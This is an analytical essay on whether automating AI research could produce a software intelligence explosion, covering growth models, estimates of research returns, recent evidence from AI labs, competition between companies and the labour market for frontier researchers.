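Developers now use AI in their own research, so a better model can help them build the next one. The estimates that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to sixteen weeks leave out this feedback, because they treat the speed-up as a single gain. If the feedback is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating even without adding people or chips. Otherwise, each improvement will bring some further progress, but the effect will die away.

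### A chain reaction

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine much cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that whether one follows depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces.

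Suppose that each improvement in AI similarly sets off *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are released late. Without them *k* was 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough for a *k* of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on the delay between generations. A developer can use a software improvement fairly quickly, but one that requires a new chip factory takes years to feed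 back into research.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. If *k* is below 1, each further gain takes so much more work that progress gradually stops. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI contributes to growth much as human inventors already do, and no single system matters much. If *k* is far above 1, an AI quickly improves itself beyond human abilities. He supports this last case by pointing out that people have never been able to use the results of science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do something equivalent.

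He does not offer the pile as evidence about AI. Unlike uranium, an AI might look for ways around an obstacle. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would start the reaction, and nobody understands intelligence that well.

### The standard model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the feedback with a toy example. An AI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the developer can run twice as many AIs on the same chips. Later discoveries are harder, so each doubling takes more papers than the one before. If it takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If it takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and in theory an infinite number of doublings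 fits into eight months. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as many papers, because the number of AIs writing them also doubles.

Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let *A* be the efficiency of a developer's AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and let *E* be research effort. Then

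growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures crowding. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at once make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* slows growth by 29 per cent unless effort rises. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*, the number of times *A* doubles when total research effort doubles.

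As long as people do the research, effort depends on how many researchers a developer can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort depends on the software as well. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *E* = *cA*, where *c* stands for the chips. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *c*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>.

If *λ* is larger than *β*, which is the same as *r* being above 1, growth speeds up as *A* rises. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by

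2<sup>*λ*(1 − 1/*r*)</sup>.

With *λ* at 0.6, that is about 1.07 when *r* is 1.2 and about 0.84 when *r* is 0.7. These small differences compound. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take 7.5 months at *r* = 1.2, ten months at *r* = 1 and 25 months at *r* = 0.7. At *r* = 1.2, the equation makes *A* infinite after about 15 months. Real software has limits, so the equation must stop holding before then.

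The thresholds for *r* and Yudkowsky's *k* differ slightly. Fermi's pile grew exponentially with *k* just above 1, whereas software grows exponentially when *r* is exactly 1 and faster than exponentially when *r* is above 1.

Good was therefore too confident in writing "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that even fully automated research need not keep accelerating, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI improves. Automation would still cause a jump in speed when it arrived. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and *r* was 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing markedly. They compare this thirtyfold improvement, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together. They ignore crowding,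 so their slowdown is steeper than in the example above.

### Estimates of *r*

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting *r* is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

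For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had data only on the average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing relevant papers. All four central estimates are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 |
| Linear programming, used to find the best plan within given limits | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
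| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| The whole American economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Software research seems to have much higher returns than research in general. But the computer-vision figure measures the cost of training a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a model needs. The step from *E* to *cA* requires a measure of how many AI researchers a developer can run on its chips, which neither figure provides.

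Eth and Davidson began with similar figures and raised them, because better software also gives models new abilities and post-training improvements add to those in pre-training. Their best guess was an *r* between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, since growing compute may have made many past discoveries possible.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, shows how such a guess is made. They start from 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8 to account for improved abilities. Including post-training raises it to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to find new methods on. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because the easiest discoveries will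 already have been made by 2030. That leaves 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The result depends heavily on each step. Without the doubling for improved abilities, the same calculation gives 0.6, and progress slows instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden based the doubling partly on small machine-learning experiments and partly on studies of human productivity, which pointed to factors of about 1.7 and 2.5.

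Their *r* is also *λ*/*β* multiplied by *α*, the weight of thinking as opposed to compute in research, which they put at 0.5. Their central values are 0.6 for *λ* and 0.25 for *β*, so *λ*/*β* is 2.4 and *r* is 1.2. The threshold is still 1, but each doubling of software raises the growth rate by only about 3.5 per cent at first, half as much as in the example above.

Davidson and Houlden used these ranges to simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research at one company. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as a human researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. They guess that this would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with 8 as the middle value. At that middle value, software efficiency would double about every 11 days, compared with the three months they assume it took before. They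 also guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits, with *r* falling as it improves.

They conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. All of this progress would have to come from software, because the number of chips is fixed. They attribute only half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress would require six years of software progress at the recent rate.

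These forecasts depend on the size of the initial jump as well as on *r*. A large jump can produce three years of progress in one year even if *r* is slightly below 1, while a small jump may not, even if *r* is above 1. The simulation also leaves out pauses for safety checks, so it describes what the technology would allow a company to do. Davidson and Houlden write that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

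### Why nobody knows *r* well

Research effort is hard to count. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from elsewhere in AI, such as the transformer's residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network and came from work on image recognition. A count of one company's staff leaves out the academic research the company uses. If effort outside the company grows more slowly than effort inside it, counting only the company's staff overstates the growth in effort and makes *r* look too low.

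The output is no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast improved algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. One study finds that the compute needed for pre-training falls threefold a year, while another, covering all of training, finds a tenfold fall. A third finds a 2.5-fold fall for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, *r* is the logarithm of the yearly improvement divided by the logarithm of 3. The estimates then imply values of 1, 2.1, 0.8 and 0.4, so whether *r* is above or below the threshold depends on which study is used.

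The equation may also be wrong for this purpose. Jones wrote it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to a sudden increase of many hundredfold. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

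Many weak researchers may not equal one strong researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the usual model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. It treats that as implausible and separates two kinds of progress. AI can become able to do more research tasks, or it can use less compute for the tasks it has already mastered. Running more copies helps only with tasks that AI can already do.

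Experiments could settle more than further analysis of old data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. But a company would have to be willing to publish the results, and its rivals would learn a good deal from them about where to spend their money.

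### Revenue as a second source of feedback

The feedback described so far runs entirely through software, and a company could use it without selling anything. Deployment adds another kind of feedback, in which better models bring in more money, which pays for more research, which produces better models.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study both routes together. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. The resulting increase in output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, or ever faster, if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, with software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of work elsewhere automated, modelled growth becomes infinite within six years.

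Cunningham and colleagues apply the same idea to the revenue of a single AI company. In their model, acceleration sustains itself when three quantities add up to more than 1:

software feedback + money spent on training and data + money spent on research compute > 1.

Each quantity measures how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces through that route. Suppose software feedback returns 0.6, training and data 0.3, and research compute 0.2. No route is close to 1 alone, but together they total 1.1. A company that kept its results to itself would lose the 0.5 from the last two routes, which depend on money, unless it could raise the money another way.

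Research can often pay for itself by funding further research. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies cover most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. A product therefore affects research partly by changing investors' expectations, and only its sales are sure to benefit the company that deploys it.

Revenue also takes time to feed back into research, because customers have to adopt a product and suppliers have to build chips and data centres. It could still push research past the point where it pays for itself, but growth would be slow. Because of these delays, Cunningham and colleagues focus their calculations on software. They consider it self-evident that revenue already feeds back for a single company, which can buy more chips without raising the price much. This is harder for the whole field, because its members are bidding for the same chips.

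Feedback through the wider economy still looks weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But automated research could eventually spread to hardware too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that feedback would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for designing better chips and 80 per cent for producing more of them. The routes that seem most likely to sustain acceleration are therefore also the slowest, and the ones that need money from customers or investors.

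### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how strong the software feedback is now, using Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on which doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at about 1, progress accelerates by itself only if a 4.5-point gain also more than doubles the research the company gets done, which requires roughly 15 per cent more research for each point.

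Anthropic's figures suggest less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, a little over half of what is needed. If that share is 0.56 and stays there, extra effort that would have improved software by 1 per cent improves it by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 per cent. So each unit of research leads to more than half a unit of further research, but not yet a full unit.

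The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the feedback is probably even weaker. But an average over 16 points wouldn't show a recent increase. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

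Other measures of productivity point the same way but are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as before, which it says almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a July note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

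A direct test in July gave less impressive results. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1 per cent improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on an already very fast record. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved it by about 1.5 and 1 per cent, and two older models made no real improvement. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4 per cent. Both leading companies have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence about mid-2026 than about now.

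The most striking change in results is at OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts the company's pre-training loss (lower is better) at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. METR calculates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

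OpenAI attributes that change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It gives automation only part of the credit, although the change looks like feedback from automated research. Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon. After a modest improvement, one model began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another, and he thinks fundamental advances in pre-training could start arriving in the same way as early as 2027. The size of the change is also somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

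An acceleration can also come from a new technique without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. It found no speedup on the fourth, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks with few attempts and no outside tools. We can learn little about *r* from a jump of that kind. We also can't conclude from faster progress alone that *r* is above 1, because effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months.

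Google DeepMind's statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress seem to conflict. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It also said that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

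Both statements could be true. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up improvement, if its help only offsets the growing difficulty of the problems. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loosest definition of "recursive self-improvement" could cover almost any technology, so they ask instead whether an acceleration can sustain itself. Google's October figures are more useful evidence than a remark in an interview, because they cover both the pace of progress and the amount of human help behind it.

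Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap between tests and ordinary work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on standard tests implied. The tests favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier.

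This unevenness could also cut an acceleration short. Suppose half of a developer's computing costs come from a process that AI is good at improving, and half from one that it can't improve. Even if AI made the first process free, total costs would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such an acceleration a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also learns to improve the second process.

### What this means for leads and leaks

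Suppose two companies have the same chips and follow the standard model, and the leader automates its research two months before its rival. Each company's first doubling of software takes a month, and *λ* is 0.6. The rival follows the same path two months later, so the lead stays at two months whatever *r* is. But the resulting gap in capability depends heavily on *r*.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
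|---|---|---|
| Time the leader needs for ten doublings | 7.5 months | 25 months |
| Leader's software efficiency at that point, compared with the rival's | 11 times | 1.3 times |
| Time the rival then saves by copying a 10 per cent improvement | 3 days | 3 weeks |

When *r* is above 1, a short lead grows into a very large advantage. A leader that stopped for two months to work on safety would give up all of that advantage, but with such capable AI it might get a great deal of safety work done in that time. When *r* is below 1, the advantage shrinks even if the leader never stops.

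Leaks of a single technique show the opposite pattern. At the start, copying a 10 per cent improvement saves the rival about four days whether *r* is above or below 1. Later it saves less time if *r* is above 1, because the rival could soon have made the improvement itself, and more if *r* is below 1. A rival that stole everything, including the software and the knowledge behind it, would gain two months in both cases, but with *r* at 1.2 its software would immediately become 11 times as efficient.

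The time saved does not grow even when *r* is above 1, just as it did not with Conjecture's two exponential curves. More chips, by contrast, speed up the rival's whole path. A company with half the leader's chips would advance from any given level at only about two-thirds of the leader's pace, so it would start falling behind again after a theft.

While people still do most of the research, a copied result loses value over time. It puts the rival further ahead than it would have been, but leaves the same researchers with harder problems to solve. If software efficiency triples every year, the rival loses half the gain after about 15 months at *r* = 1.2 and after nine months at *r* = 0.7. This would make early leaks, such as those from 2023's products, less important now than they seemed at the time. The investment those products attracted does not fade in this way, and can keep research effort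 higher for years.

Leaking an AI that can do research by itself would be a much more serious loss than leaking any one technique. A rival that was a year from automating its own research would get there up to a year sooner. Selling access to such an AI could help rivals in a similar way without any copying, as happened on a smaller scale when Alibaba's engineers used Claude in their work.

Continuing exchange between companies can matter more than a single leak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that shared improvements can make the field as a whole self-amplifying even when no single developer is. Suppose each improvement at any of three companies leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements there, and each company can use half of what the other two find. Each improvement then leads to 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.2, further improvements across the field. If the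 companies stopped learning from one another, the figure for each would fall back to 0.6. A single leak would not raise it again, but a steady flow of products, papers and departing staff could.

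## How far money can buy researchers

Money from a successful product can pay for more research only if there are people to do it. How much the supply of researchers grows when pay rises (the supply elasticity) determines how much of the money goes into higher pay instead.

### How extra spending divides

Suppose AI companies together employ *N* researchers at average pay *w*, so that their wage bill is *B* = *wN*. The supply elasticity *ε* describes how many more people do this work when pay rises:

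*N* = *kw*<sup>*ε*</sup>,

where *k* is a constant. If pay doubles, the number of researchers grows by a factor of 2<sup>*ε*</sup> and the wage bill by a factor of 2<sup>1 + *ε*</sup>. Solving for *N* and *w* in terms of *B* shows that

*N* is proportional to *B*<sup>*ε*/(1 + *ε*)</sup>, and *w* to *B*<sup>1/(1 + *ε*)</sup>.

For a small rise in the wage bill, this gives the earlier rule that the number of researchers grows by *ε*/(1 + *ε*) times the percentage rise in the bill, and higher pay accounts for the rest. If *ε* is 0.5, spending 10 per cent more adds about 3 per cent more researchers and raises pay by about 7 per cent. Doubling the number of researchers would require four times the pay, and the wage bill would be eight times as large because existing researchers would get the higher rate too.

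### What happened to scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined whether American government spending on research raises scientists' pay. Most research spending goes on pay, and he argued that the supply of scientists and engineers is quite inelastic. Using pay data from the Current Population Survey of American households, he found that scientists' pay rose significantly when the government spent more. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence, gained the most. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such rise, according to the article *rerouting the pork barrel*. That makes it less likely that something unrelated was raising engineers' pay.

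Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effect may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a programme that seemed to produce 100 units of extra research really produced 67 to 77, so most of the effect was real. But firms that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research. Universities and small companies are in a similar position when a boom at the largest AI developers raises pay.

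Later work supports the effect on pay more clearly than the harm to other firms. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004. When the share of researchers' pay that a tax scheme covered rose by a tenth, pay rose by about 2 per cent, and by slightly more in the long run. Some of this rise may reflect bargaining rather than a shortage of researchers, since staff can ask for part of a subsidy even when their employer could easily replace them. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence budgets to study industries in OECD countries and firms in France, and found that public money increased private research. Both results can hold, because a firm may expand its research despite higher salaries if publicly funded work opens up enough new opportunities.

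Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, estimated the elasticity from American patent applications between 1970 and 2019. They measured how many more inventors work in a technical field when its patents become more valuable, using patent value as a proxy for what inventors expect to earn. A 1 per cent rise in value attracted only 0.14 per cent more inventors within a year. The figure fell from 0.17 before 1996 to 0.07 afterwards, perhaps because growing specialisation makes it harder to change fields. Over ten years it was between 0.12 and 0.3, since a biology student can switch to computer science for graduate school even if a working biologist can't.

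With these elasticities, 10 per cent more spending on pay would divide as follows.

| Elasticity | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (within a year, 1996–2019) | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.14 (within a year, 1970–2019) | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.3 (over ten years, highest estimate) | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 3.3% | 6.7% |

This matters for the dispute over ChatGPT, which Christiano thought might have raised AI investment by 2 to 5 per cent. If the increase was 4 per cent and all of it had gone on pay (in reality, much of it went on chips), an elasticity of 0.14 means it would have increased the number of researchers by about 0.5 per cent. With a crowding exponent of 0.6, progress would have been 0.3 per cent faster, gaining about a day a year instead of a week.

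AI may also be easier to enter than most fields. The positive estimates for single fields range from 0.016 for one kind of computer memory to 2.27 for electronic circuitry. AI companies recruit mathematicians and physicists as well as computer scientists, often in competition with trading firms. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* puts typical first-year pay at those firms at $450,000 to $650,000 for people with doctorates in machine learning and related subjects. So suitable people exist outside AI, but they are expensive to hire.

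Some trading firms have responded by paying for doctorates. G-Research, for example, funds 43 students at eight British universities. This eventually adds researchers, but it takes years. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, urged governments to do the same, arguing that subsidising companies' demand for scientists achieves little if universities don't train more of them. A successful AI product raises demand for researchers, but it increases supply only as students notice the salaries.

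### Moving people between companies

A company that hires a rival's researchers gains their work and some of what they know. The field gains only if they get more done at the new company, for instance because they have more chips there. Suppose ten researchers each complete 1 unit of work a month at one company and would complete 1.2 at another. If they move, the second company gains 12 units a month and the first loses 10, so the field gains 2.

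Hiring from the leader can even delay the first arrival of a capability. Suppose the leader is 24 months from the capability and a follower is 30 months away, each with 100 researchers, and ten people move from the leader to the follower. With the same crowding exponent, the leader now needs 25.6 months and the follower 28.3. The gap falls from six months to under three, but the capability first arrives about a month and a half later. The follower would have to learn a great deal from its new staff to get there before month 24.

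A company may also hire researchers mainly so that rivals can't, which Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call defensive hiring. When an established firm hires more researchers, pay rises across its field, and some newcomers can no longer afford to compete. The tactic works best where higher pay attracts few additional researchers. In American data, more research spending by established firms predicted fewer new firms and slower productivity growth in the same industry, especially where the supply of researchers responded little to pay. In their model, the tactic slows progress if the newcomers it prices out would have discovered more per researcher than the established firm does.

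宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, thinks the largest AI companies set pay roughly according to how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. On that view, a very high salary reflects what the employer stands to lose more than how much research the person will add.

### What Meta bought

In 2025 Meta made the most conspicuous attempt to buy a place at the frontier, which 이 describes in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang joined Meta to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, contacted candidates himself. He hired the three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. Ruoming Pang, the head of Apple's model team, joined after reportedly being offered more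 than $200 million over several years.

Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People at Meta called that exaggerated, and one of the researchers from Zurich denied having received such a bonus. OpenAI still began revising its own pay, so Meta's offers also raised the cost of employing the people who stayed.

The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). It was already within a few points of the best model on Epoch AI's index. An update in July still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding measure (Fortune, 2026). In September, version 1.3, then available only to Meta's partners, ranked third on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores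 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026).

In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. By November, newer models from Google and Anthropic were competing for first place. That month Meta released a small model, Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that it cost about a third as much per task as an Anthropic model with the same score. Scores from different months are not comparable, since Muse Wonder scored 52 in the October figures and 44 in the November ones.

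Meta went from a new unit to a close second in about 15 months. Hiring doesn't explain all of this, because Meta also trained Muse Wonder at a new gigawatt-scale data centre. But the new staff probably made a real difference, because money and chips alone had not kept Meta at the front. Meta was already rich in 2025, when it was accused of training its Llama 4 model on test questions, which a former executive denied.

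It is much less clear that the field as a whole gained. OpenAI lost people who had worked on its most advanced models. About a dozen important researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation in 2025 for Meta and other companies, and Apple's core model team had only 50 to 60 members. Those who left may well get more done at companies with more chips, in which case Apple lost less than its rivals gained. Over one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI that 宁 cites, so its spending changed who worked there much more than it changed the size of the staff.

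### Pay and departures in 2026

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and paid them about £2.3 million each, 109 per cent more than the year before, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. The pay figure includes sales and policy staff, so leading researchers probably got more. About two-thirds of the pay was in shares. A popular product can therefore help a company recruit before the product makes any profit, because the same number of shares is worth more when investors value the company more highly.

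Pay in China has risen quickly as well. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes an engineer at a large company who says that ordinary researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million a year earlier. Doctoral interns in the most important areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, whereas two years ago they averaged 10,000 yuan a month.

High pay has not stopped people from leaving. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large internet companies in a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's models, and about 30 of those went to Tencent. Others joined companies in traditional industries or founded start-ups that apply AI to a particular business. Moves from ByteDance to Tencent don't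 change the total number of researchers in the field, but a founder who stops training general models reduces the number doing frontier research, at least for a while. The start-up may, however, add to demand for that research.

Some start-ups become competitors at the frontier, as Anthropic did after its founders left OpenAI. Investors are eager to back people with the right experience. Wallstreetcn describes Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who had trained models on more than 4,000 chips. When he left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he refused to see most of them. Defensive hiring seems to work poorly for people like him, because a higher salary has to compete with the prospect of owning a large part of a new company.

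Researchers also care about things other than money. World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* reports that Seed tries to offer 50 per cent more than OpenAI or Anthropic when a candidate has offers from both. Many still prefer the American companies for the working hours and the chance to work on the most advanced models. Even senior engineers at Meta may accept a lower position to join Anthropic. A company whose models lead the field can therefore recruit for less money, which tends to widen its lead.

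Countries can draw researchers from one another, as companies do. The United States gained 2,145 more AI researchers than it lost in 2025, while China lost 1,729 more than it gained, according to Carnegie China figures in the same article. The supply of researchers is therefore more elastic for American developers than for the world as a whole, partly because they can hire from other countries.

### How many people can do frontier research

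Aaron Sines, who recruits AI staff at the firm Razoroo, estimates that about 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can build and deploy a large general model. A Chinese headhunter told the news outlet 36Kr that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run, according to Wallstreetcn. When ByteDance began to recruit leading researchers intensively in 2024, its list had a few hundred names. Recruiters have an interest in making talent look scarce, but ByteDance's list is independent evidence of a small pool.

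These numbers are far below the size of the AI workforce. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, though many of them do no research. The consultancy Bain's forecast of a shortage of AI skills has little bearing on frontier research, which needs much rarer experience. Bain expects American employers to want over 1.3 million people with AI skills in 2027 and to find fewer than 645,000.

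The numbers are small partly because recruiters count only people who have already trained a large model, and only companies with very large computing clusters can offer that experience. ChinaTechNews quotes a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Experienced people are therefore scarce partly because there are few places to learn. Building another large cluster would create more of them, so over a few years it may increase the supply of researchers more than spending the same money on salaries.

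Evidence that a few people contribute most of the progress is weaker. Zuckerberg said that work at the frontier needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads. Only a few people in each Chinese model team earn over 100 million yuan a year, but someone can earn that much because a rival fears losing them, as 宁 argues. Individual moves between companies are more informative. Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, and Wallstreetcn credits him with quick advances there in models that handle images and video. But ByteDance had plenty of chips and many capable engineers, and nobody knows how long those advances would have taken without him.

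### The tasks that still need people

It may seem odd that researchers are so expensive when AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. The economist Benjamin Jones, who calculated the returns to innovation with Summers, offers an explanation. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a range of tasks in which a great deal of one cannot fully make up for too little of another. Suppose AI does a share *γ* of the tasks at almost no cost, and the researchers who used to do them move to the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportion, it speeds up by a factor of at most

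1/(1 − *γ*).

The speedup is twofold when AI does half the tasks and tenfold when it does nine-tenths. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the gains are larger. With Jones's bottleneck parameter *θ* at −1, they are fourfold and a hundredfold, respectively.

Making AI better at tasks it already does helps less and less. In Jones's model, a 1 per cent improvement speeds up research by 1 per cent multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to machines. If *θ* is −1 and AI does half the tasks at a hundredth of what people would cost, machines get only 9 per cent of spending and people get the other 91 per cent. Making AI 10 per cent better then speeds up research by less than 1 per cent. Jones's model would therefore predict high pay if AI wrote nearly all the code but people still had to do some of the other work.

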